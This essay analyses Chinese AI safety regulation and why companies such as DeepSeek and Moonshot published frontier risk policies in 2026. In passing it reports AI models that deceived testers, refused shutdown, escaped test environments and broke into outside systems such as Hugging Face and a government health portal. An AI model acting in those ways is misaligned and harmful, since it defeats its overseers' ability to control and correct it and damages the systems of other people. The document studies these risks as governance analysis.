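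OhmyNews reports that the framework covers all the catastrophic risks debated in the United States and discusses models that deceived their testers or refused to shut down. It also covers threats to state ideology, the loss of cultural diversity, limits on carbon emissions and other countries' export controls. It includes five grades of risk, which regulators could later use to set different duties for different models. They have not done so yet, and Zhang and colleagues describe the framework as non-binding guidance.

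Colville reports that Party cadres below the top leadership have also been studying international theories of AI's "catastrophic risks".

### What a company must do before launch

China's binding Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Before launching such a service, a company must register it and pass a security assessment. Among other things, the company must show that the model upholds core socialist values, does not discriminate, respects individual rights and is reasonably reliable.

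TC260's standard GB/T 45654-2025 turns these aims into a procedure. It is formally a recommended standard, but companies use it to prepare for the mandatory assessment. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has two steps:

1. Documents: the company shows that its training data are lawful, that it followed the rules for labelling them, and that it has a plan for monitoring the service after launch.
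2. Tests: the company shows that the model does not pose any of 31 listed risks. These concern content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, individual rights and the reliability of the service.

The company must also maintain its bank of at least 2,000 test questions and meet numerical thresholds. The CAC has specialised teams that check whether a model answers politically sensitive questions acceptably often (Singer and Sheehan, 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*). Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

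None of the five risk groups covers catastrophic capabilities, so a model could pass on all 31 risks without anyone measuring whether it can, for example, break into a hospital network. Some questions in the question bank may touch on such dangers, but a model can pass them by refusing to answer.

In a February 2024 draft, TC260 told developers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, and mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The draft set no test or pass mark for these risks, and they did not become a category in the 2025 standard. Still, the draft was probably the closest the scientists' concern had come to the rules for launching a model.

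Scholars influenced these rules more when they wanted them loosened. The CAC's first draft, in April 2023, would have made developers ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all training data and outputs, a requirement that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible to meet. Researchers held roundtables and proposed softer wording, while Baidu and other companies lobbied privately for similar changes. The final version adopted many of the suggestions. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan expressed the mood in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

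She has since said, as quoted in ChinAI, that regulation of advanced AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' "ethical conduct" and prompt reports to the government. Companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents, so the reporting duty has some legal force, but it applies after something has gone wrong.

### The CAICT tests

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has tested for at least one dangerous capability. In July 2025 it examined 15 models that write computer code, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get a model to write complete attack code. This is close to what Shanghai AI Laboratory calls uplift, and is far more relevant to catastrophic risk than a question about Taiwan.

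CAICT left most of the detailed results anonymous, so readers cannot tell which of the three companies made the two high-risk models, and any one of them could have made both. CAICT may have promised anonymity to persuade the companies to cooperate, and the companies may have received their own results. But a customer choosing between Qwen and GLM could not use the ratings, and neither could a scientist checking whether a later version was safer.

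CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new kind of content-security risk. CAICT also reported that harmful answers from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke them.

The first version of CAICT's safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether a model seeks power or is hostile to humanity. An update in early 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact. All 15 models in a later report hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Jeff Ding noted the narrower scope in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. He later corrected himself after finding tests of coding models that he had missed, but those tests do not replace the questions about power seeking.

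In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests include ones for the security of coding models and AI agents. Taking part is not a condition of launch, so a company that expects an embarrassing result can presumably stay out.

### New rules for agents and exports

Regulators became more specific about loss of control after AI agents spread in early 2026. Chinese technology companies and local governments quickly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's software. In March, China's national cyber emergency centre warned that OpenClaw could misread instructions and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators moved to restrict its use in state-owned firms and government agencies. Zhang and colleagues rightly say that such damage falls short of a catastrophe,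 but the regulators' response shows that officials will limit a popular AI product when they see a concrete danger to their own systems.

In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. It treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to CNA. Developers have to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. Of the official texts, this one comes closest to turning the scientists' fear into something developers can act on. However, The Straits Times describes the policy as guidelines, and neither it nor CNA mentions penalties or a performance standard that agents must meet.

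A mandatory national standard could supply both. China has begun drafting one on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA would be the first in the world. If it requires tests of whether an agent obeys shutdown commands, developers would have to address the kind of failure that Fangcun found in DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The standard could instead require only access permissions and activity logs, which are useful but would reveal much less about a model that tries to evade control. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape test environments and attack real systems, which suggests that the regulator is considering the harder problem of models that evade control.

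The government has also cited human control of AI as a reason to restrict exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministry cited the danger of non-state groups attacking critical infrastructure, also a main worry of the London signatories.

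But the proposed export-control thresholds do not measure danger directly. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists them as two trillion parameters, 10^26 computing operations, or a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. News reports differ on whether a model must also have been trained on "important" Chinese data. A very large model could need a licence even if it has no skill at hacking, while a smaller model that hacks well might not need one unless another part of the list covers it. The Straits Times reports that the rankings include safety, so a model could come under the controls because it scored well on safety.

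The draft would exempt open-source technology that is already public, and exporters of other open-source AI could get streamlined or automatic licences. The draft therefore might not stop a company from publishing dangerous weights. Companies could also keep offering many AI services abroad through websites and APIs. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

One of the commerce ministry's new rules took effect immediately. It requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies before making them, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. ChinaTalk thinks the government wants the data to decide what to license, and describes the export list as a way to use China's strong position in certain technologies as leverage. The government could also be motivated by safety, but a developer can comply with the registration rule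 without testing for dangerous capabilities.

The main texts have the following effects on developers.

| Text | Content on catastrophic risk | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, August 2023 | None reported | Binding before launch |
| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | AI security listed with earthquakes and infectious diseases | No known duty |
| GB/T 45654-2025, April 2025 | No category for it among the 31 risks | Recommended, but used for the mandatory assessment |
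| Emergency guidelines for generative AI, September 2025 | AI-generated cyberattacks among the incidents covered | Guidance |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | General duties, no reported penalties |
| Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Loss of control, self-improvement, deception of testers | Guidance |
| Export controls, October 2026 | Misuse and human control given as reasons | Registration binding, the rest proposed |

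### Could emergency law require safety frameworks?

Zhang and colleagues argue that China could close the gap using its existing emergency-management system. The country's Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and rebuilding. A frontier safety framework fits the first two. A developer prepares by writing down dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards for each, and it monitors by testing its models at set intervals. This would give companies a practical way to act on Xi's call for early warning.

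The comparison is sensible, but the law itself does not seem to give the proposal its force. Zhang and colleagues cite no article of it that obliges a developer to set a capability threshold. The proposal's force comes from the CAC's registration system, which they would change in two ways. Companies would have to include in their records a safety framework with several thresholds above the model's current level. They would also have to test for catastrophic risks, perhaps using Shanghai AI Laboratory's test suite, and report the results.

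If this rule had applied in December 2025, DeepSeek would have needed such a framework and such tests before offering V3.2 to the Chinese public, and the CAC could have refused to register the service. DeepSeek instead released V3.2 with no documented safety tests.

It is less clear whether the rule would have delayed the release of the weights. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public, so DeepSeek might have argued that a downloadable file was not a service. To prevent that argument, the rule would have to mention open weights explicitly. The public might also have learned nothing about the results. Zhang and colleagues want companies to report them to the CAC, but outside scientists may not be able to read those reports as they could a published safety case.

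The quality of the frameworks is another difficulty, because Zhang and colleagues leave open whether regulators or companies should set the thresholds. If companies could choose their own, DeepSeek's December policy might well qualify, even though its tiers change with competitors' models. Regulators would need people who can judge a biology test, whereas the CAC's experience is in checking whether an answer is acceptable. CnAISDA's members could supply some of that expertise, which would give the network the domestic role it has lacked.

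Zhang and colleagues also admit that frameworks work best for dangers that people have foreseen and can measure. Companies may under-report their results, and government rules may become too rigid. A framework also does little for the other two phases, when officials would need ways to cut off a model's computing power or withdraw public access to it.

Their best argument is that the state has already shown it can do something similar. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. A regulator that can delay a whole industry's products over content could also ask for a few more tests. The proposal would also make it harder for a Chinese company to weaken its safety commitments, as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy in February 2026.

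A new law would give the rules for companies a firmer basis. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have drafted a model AI law that would require developers to assess risks before and during deployment. The State Council has put AI legislation in its work plans, but Singer and Sheehan report that China postponed a comprehensive law while it was trying to catch up with American companies. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that research into broader legislation was speeding up.

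### Reactions to American calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. On 14 September *China Daily*, a state newspaper, described their call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. *Global Times* accused Anthropic of using a "Cold War playbook", and the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering". The state security minister had written the day before that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

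The editorials came out within a day of Framework 3.0, in which TC260 expressed concern about AI escaping human control. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. *China Daily* objected mainly to a plan by three American companies that excluded China. That objection was reasonable, since a slowdown on the companies' terms could preserve their lead. *Global Times* argued that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control. As CNA reports them, neither objection implies that advanced AI is safe.

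Guo spoke more mildly the next day. He said countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI from getting out of control, and pointed to the new framework as part of China's contribution, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He also said no country or company could solve the problem alone.

Still, the accusation may make it awkward for Chinese scientists to argue for delays. In April Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had asked developers to hold back models with dangerous cyber capabilities. This was a narrower request than a general slowdown, but opponents could present it as helping the Americans. The wider Chinese debate was less hostile than the editorials. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found that people in technology and policy were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright, much like their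 counterparts in the United States.

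## Why the concern did not become company policy sooner

According to MIRI, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in July 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". DeepSeek published a policy on when it would withhold a model's weights nearly three and a half years later. The delay has seven plausible explanations. A convincing one should also explain why Moonshot and DeepSeek acted before the much richer Alibaba and Tencent, and why they acted in the autumn of 2026.

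### Advisers without power over companies

Yao, Zhang and Xue advise officials and meet foreign scientists, but none of them decides what a company spends on safety, whom it hires or when it releases a model. CnAISDA, the network that Yao and Xue helped build, has no such power either.

Paul Triolo sees the same limit at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Asia Society, an American institution, sent him and other contributors to the World AI Conference in July 2026. In the resulting collection, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he calls the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable Chinese institution for evaluating frontier models. But he finds little public evidence that it has the legal authority to demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether a regulator approves the model.

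China Media Project accepts that some Chinese scientists may be sincere, but doubts that they can push against the state's priorities. Provincial governments have often ignored safety rules to meet growth targets, as they did with environmental rules in the 1990s, and the State Council now wants AI to reach 70% of society and the economy within two years. Alvin Graylin, another of the Asia Society's contributors, reports that local leaders are judged on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. Those targets give them little reason to welcome a delayed release.

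If this explanation is right, official documents should change first, and companies should follow only when someone who can affect their business takes up the concern. The order of events fits, since in September 2024 the government-backed risk framework mentioned AI competing with humans for control, two years before Moonshot or DeepSeek acted.

However, Bengio and Hinton have no power over budgets at OpenAI or Anthropic either, and both companies published safety frameworks much earlier than Chinese companies did. A lack of formal power therefore cannot explain the whole difference. The concern must have reached the American companies in some other way.

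### Safety as compliance

Graylin's conversations at the conference are the most direct evidence of how Chinese companies saw safety shortly before the change. He concluded that their laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Developers do what the government requires and already find the requirements burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found comparatively little attention to weapons misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

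Graylin does not name the people he spoke to or say how many there were, and developers everywhere complain about regulation. Lingua Sinica's notes are also limited, since the visitors met only a few people at each company and could not tell how typical those people were.

Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. He thinks the Chinese understanding of *anquan* is beginning to include loss of control and weapons, and he calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. Triolo writes mostly about institutes and standards bodies, while Graylin writes about companies, so their accounts conflict less than they appear to. A developer can send staff to a safety workshop without changing how it releases its next model.

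If this explanation is right, companies will test carefully for whatever the internet regulator checks and do little else until the rules change. The first part fits the record well. DeepSeek and Z.ai enforced political limits on their models' answers when neither had published a frontier safety framework. Companies' disclosures have also tended to follow official attention. When DeepSeek explained how it filters training data and warned of false answers and abuse, it said it wanted to help people use its models. Chow noted in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that Beijing was stepping up its oversight of the industry at the time.

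The second part is less clear. No known Chinese rule required Moonshot to remove hacking data or DeepSeek to write a red-line analysis. Lingua Sinica's visitors described the regulator as hands-off "for now". Companies may have been preparing for rules they expected, such as the mandatory standard for agents or the new export controls. That would fit the explanation, but counting expected rules also makes the explanation harder to disprove, because some new Chinese AI rule is nearly always on the way.

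### Computing power, competition and the price of a test

Several of Graylin's contacts blamed American chip restrictions. They said a laboratory short of computing power has less to spare for testing and is more likely to cut corners. They also said the US government would supply more chips if safety were its real aim. Companies that want to buy chips have an interest in making this argument.

The shortage is real. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that their engineers lose time adapting models to them. Money is also tighter. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent.

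Competition makes a delay more expensive. Graylin writes that the 2025 conference had more than 100 models on display and far fewer a year later. Text models earn little inside China, so companies increasingly depend on foreign customers, who can switch to a competitor's model.

The usual reply is that basic tests are cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million. It allows $25 million for similar work at OpenAI, and its guess for the cost of training GPT-6 is $25–75 billion. On these figures, testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training.

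Those figures do not carry over directly to China. For a hypothetical company that spent $250 million on training, the same $25 million programme would cost a tenth as much as the training. People at AI laboratories told Astral Codex Ten that much of the cost comes from complexity and staff, which may burden a small company more than a large one. But a Chinese developer could begin with much less, since Shanghai AI Laboratory has already published a testing toolkit, and writing down which results would stop a release takes hardly any computing power.

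The comparison between companies is stronger evidence against the scarcity explanation, at least for missing documents. Scarcity is still a reasonable explanation for limited testing. Moonshot published a before-and-after cyber score and DeepSeek published a risk policy, but Alibaba and Tencent should have moved first if scarcity were the main obstacle. DeepSeek's large investment round became public in November, two weeks before the policy, but the company probably needed longer than that to design its tiers and set up a committee.

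### A governable tool or a weak model

Company leaders may also have thought there was little to worry about. There are two versions of this explanation, and they predict different things.

One explanation is that leaders see AI as a powerful tool that ordinary management can keep under control. According to CNA, Chinese policymakers hold this view and generally expect technical standards, regulation and state oversight to contain the risks. Graylin found a similar view in the laboratories, where people define artificial general intelligence as a system "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Leaders who think this way might worry about unemployment long before they worry about a model resisting shutdown.

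In November 2025, for example, Chen Deli, a senior figure at DeepSeek, publicly warned of AI's "dangerous" effects on society. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, found this notable because DeepSeek rarely says anything in public, and its chief executive had not appeared since a meeting with Xi that February. Chen was willing to raise an awkward subject a year before the company's risk policy, though Thorbecke's title suggests the warning was about jobs.

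In the other version, leaders accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic but think their own models are too weak to matter yet. This view was defensible. Chan put the leading Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones, and none of the models that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested in 2025 crossed its early-warning line for cyberattacks. But the laboratory was less reassuring about biology, and a lag of a few months gives a company only that long to prepare.

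If leaders held back because they thought their models were too weak to be dangerous, one would expect them to act as the models became stronger, and several did. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights over the danger of misuse, and Moonshot measured its new model's hacking ability as it rose. Moonshot's aim and DeepSeek's tiers also apply most strictly to models at the frontier, so both companies' rules more or less reflect the belief that weaker models need less caution. Leaders who simply saw AI as a tool would have had no reason to add loss of control to a risk policy when their models improved, but DeepSeek made it one of the four risks in its policy.

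The state seems to have gone through something similar earlier. Singer and Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argue that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles with the country's view of its own technological strength. Their introduction describes how R1 gave the leadership new confidence and how the leadership promised to create and improve AI laws. If companies had followed the same cycle, they would have started publishing safety policies in 2025. But DeepSeek, which made R1, released V3.2 at the end of that year without documented safety tests, so the leadership's confidence was evidently not enough to make companies follow.

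### Too few specialists and too few worried people

Companies may also have lacked staff who knew how to test for catastrophic risks. Triolo describes a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the infrastructure for testing models while institutes in Beijing decide which risks to test for and why. If this is right, most of the expertise is outside the companies, and little of it will reach them unless researchers take jobs at those companies.

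This explanation is plausible, but there are no published hiring records to test it against. The closest evidence is Z.ai's survey answers, which listed a product-safety team but no team for longer-term research. If the explanation is right, companies that recruit from the specialist institutes should act first, but outsiders don't know which companies those are.

There is some evidence against a shortage of specialists as the explanation. DeepSeek took its red lines from a published framework, so it didn't need to hire anyone who wrote it. Moonshot had its own benchmark for hacking, so it had people who could run such a test. The supply of specialists may also be improving. During a two-week visit in July 2026, described in the podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution sat in on the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing. But anyone who trains there would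 have arrived much too late to affect a release that October.

A more sceptical explanation is that there was never much concern to pass on. The same few people head CnAISDA, sign the IDAIS statements and speak to foreign journalists, which could make a small circle look like a national movement. Graylin's finding that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities supports this explanation.

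Logogram calls it "quite silly" to assume that China has no conversation about AI risk, and the podcast's host spends two and a half hours attacking the American claim that China does not care about safety. They are probably right about the country as a whole, but a lively debate among professors does not show how many engineers at Alibaba share the worry.

Signatures were a poor guide to which companies would act, however. Moonshot and DeepSeek acted despite having no known IDAIS signatories, at least up to 2025, while Z.ai, whose leaders had signed, apparently still had no framework. This suggests that something other than the scientists' persuasion led Moonshot and DeepSeek to act, though it doesn't refute the idea that few people in the companies were worried.

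### Work that nobody published

Finally, the companies may have been doing more than they disclosed and kept quiet because of Beijing's caution, as Chang and Hsiao suggest. DeepSeek's December policy may have developed from its private 2025 evaluation or from the internal risk systems that Arab 48 mentions.

Moonshot told the BBC about internal refusal tests that it had apparently not published. Its cyber benchmark was probably also in use before October, since the company could compare K3.1 Pro with K3.

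If companies had long been testing in private, their first publications should include or at least mention older results. Moonshot's comparison with the previous model is slight evidence of such testing. DeepSeek's policy sets out a procedure, and news reports about the policy mention no results from the 2025 evaluation. SemiAnalysis's count also gave all nine companies a good reason to publish any reassuring results, but none is known to have done so in the following weeks.

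Private work can explain how a company had a policy or test ready, but not why it published when it did, unless the reasons for secrecy changed at the same time.

### What happened between May and December 2026

Several things that could have influenced the companies happened within about seven months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Chinese regulators name "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents; Trump and Xi agree on AI talks |
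| June | The US government orders Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended days after its release |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; Moonshot releases K3; Xi calls for measures to prevent loss of control |
| 2 August | The EU gains the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models |
| Later in August | The EU sends its first requests for information; researchers report K3's escape from a test environment; Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 in stages |
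| 1–14 September | A Chinese regulator warns of models attacking real systems; the state security minister warns about American models; version 3.0 of the risk framework appears |
| Late September | Trump and Xi are due to meet, with AI on the agenda |
| 9 October | News reports say that Chinese companies received EU requests |
| 16 October | China proposes export controls on some AI technology |
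| 24 October | Moonshot launches K3.1 Pro with reduced hacking ability |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its safety measures, including a pause in internal training |
| 25 November | Concordia AI publishes its assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes its risk policy |

The agent incidents changed the debate for everyone because AI agents had now actually broken into systems, which had been only a theoretical risk. American models caused most of the incidents. In September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express. Moonshot had its own problems after K3's reported escape in August and Mindgard's findings in September, so it had more reason than most Chinese companies to show that it was taking precautions.

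Models were also becoming much better at hacking. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A Chinese developer could reasonably expect its own models to reach that level soon.

The diplomatic talks are harder to connect with the companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the dialogue among the most important results of the May summit in Beijing. Chinese officials might have wanted the country's companies to look responsible going into the talks, but they are not known to have asked this of Moonshot or DeepSeek. Many of the people Graylin met doubted that the United States would honour an agreement anyway.

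### The European requests

The case for European pressure is stronger. The EU's AI Office sent its first requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright.

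Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the safety questions. She confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The reports do not name the Chinese companies or establish whether they received the safety questions or only the copyright questions.

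The requests are backed by the threat of a substantial fine. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) puts the maximum for failings such as inadequate safeguards at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million. That sum would be significant for a start-up, and Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

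DeepSeek acted much as a company responding to this pressure would. The AI Office asked about outside evaluations and enclosed guidance on conducting them, and about three months later Concordia AI published an assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned. The policy that followed has much in common with the EU's Code of Practice. But the pressure can explain these actions only if DeepSeek received the safety questions, or at least expected them.

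Moonshot's removal of hacking data from its training set looks closer to the concerns behind China's own draft export controls than to those of Brussels. It does little to answer Brussels's questions about outside evaluators or monitoring. The Indian Express reports that the Chinese draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before the draft appeared, though it could have heard about the controls beforehand.

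### Which explanations fit a sudden change

The scientists' limited power over companies, and the small numbers of worried researchers and of specialists moving into industry, may well have prolonged the delay. But nothing suggests that the scientists gained power in 2026 or that either number suddenly grew, so something else must have ended the delay.

Stronger models and the expectation of new rules both fit the timing and the different steps that the two companies took. Moonshot found a dangerous skill increasing in one model and reduced it, as one would expect from a company reacting to its own measurements. DeepSeek wrote a general policy with a committee and an approval process, the sort of document a regulator asks to see.

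However, Alibaba and Tencent faced the same incidents and regulators, and neither is known to have published anything similar. This may be because they depend less on open weights. Graylin mentions that Alibaba has kept some of its models more closed, which the laboratories describe as a business decision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards later, while Moonshot and DeepSeek have to decide on safeguards before they publish the weights.

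The three most visible steps of the period, including Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, all concerned publishing model weights. Reuters and the *Financial Times* had reported in July that Beijing was considering restrictions on overseas access to China's most capable models. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, but they could have learned of the possible restrictions from the press. A company that wants to keep publishing its weights has a good reason to show officials that it can do so safely.

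This is a guess based on three companies, and too many things happened at once to separate their effects by the order of events. The dates of internal drafts would help more. If DeepSeek was already writing its policy in the spring, for example, neither the Hugging Face attack nor the EU's requests can have been the original reason for it, though they could still have affected when DeepSeek published it.

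The companies' own explanations point to stronger models. In its policy summary, DeepSeek cites more capable models and growing research on their systemic risks, while Moonshot said it aims not to extend the frontier of cyber capability. Neither company is reported to have cited the IDAIS scientists, the EU or officials in Beijing as a reason for acting.

Such statements are useful but not decisive evidence of why a company acted. Few companies would volunteer that they had acted for fear of a fine, and a Chinese company might be especially reluctant to credit a foreign regulator. The reference to research means the scientists may still have had some influence, since research on frontier risks includes work by Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose framework DeepSeek used.

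### How concern entered Western companies

At the leading American companies, some of the people in charge also warn about catastrophe. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and set up the company with safety as a stated purpose. One of them, Jack Clark, follows the subject closely and has commented that Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests seemed to be converging with American and British methods, according to AI Frontiers. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has a leader who gives warnings like those of Yao and Xue, and the closest Chinese equivalent is Zhang Peng of Z.ai.

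Employees can also bring concerns about catastrophic risk into company policy. CNA reports that researchers at Anthropic have warned in public that AI could escape control and even lead to human extinction. No comparable warnings from staff at the leading Chinese developers are on record, and the Future of Life Institute has urged Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. Not all American companies are open to dissent either. The Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what people may say about the company.

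Outside pressure has also mattered in the West. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. If regulation had that effect on companies whose leaders already talked about catastrophe, it could plausibly have had a similar effect on DeepSeek. Mistral is a counterexample, because it is based in the EU, yet the Institute gave it the lowest score of all nine companies and found that its leaders consistently play down frontier risks.

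A company whose leaders worry about AI risk may still act carelessly. The Institute concluded that the conduct of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI differed from their leaders' reassuring messages. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that its executives wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time. Elon Musk joined the September calls for slower development two months after the Institute reported finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

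Virkkunen has suggested that some of the industry's warnings may be marketing. She added that companies should not put a system on the market if they consider it very dangerous.

Still, the American companies have sometimes given up more for safety than their Chinese competitors are known to have. Yicai's Chinese edition reports that OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic postponed training its next model. Both companies had recently had serious incidents with their agents, so it may have taken an accident for their leaders to act on their stated concern when doing so was expensive.

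The seven explanations compare with the Chinese cases as follows.

| Explanation | Z.ai | Moonshot | DeepSeek | Alibaba and Tencent | Timing in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists have no power over companies | Fits: close ties but no framework | Acted with no known link to them | Partly fits: used a framework based on their red lines | Fits | Does not explain it |
| Safety means compliance | Fits most of its record | No rule required the data removal | Fits if it expected EU questions | Fits | Fits if companies act on expected rules |
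| Too little computing power and money | Possible for thin testing | Acted with less money than Alibaba | Acted after raising money, but a policy is cheap | Does not fit | Weak fit |
| AI is a tool, or the models are too weak | Fits the staged release of GLM-5.3 | Fits: hacking ability was rising | Fits its stated reason | Cannot be known | Fits, if the belief was about weak models |
| Few specialists join companies | Fits: no longer-term safety team listed | Cannot be known | Borrowed a published method | Cannot be known | Does not explain it |
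| Few people were worried | Does not fit its leaders | Acted without a known signatory | Acted without a known signatory | Fits | Does not explain it |
| Work exists but is unpublished | Claims tests, publishes few results | Fits: had internal tests | Fits: private evaluation in 2025 | Possible | Explains what was ready, but not the date |
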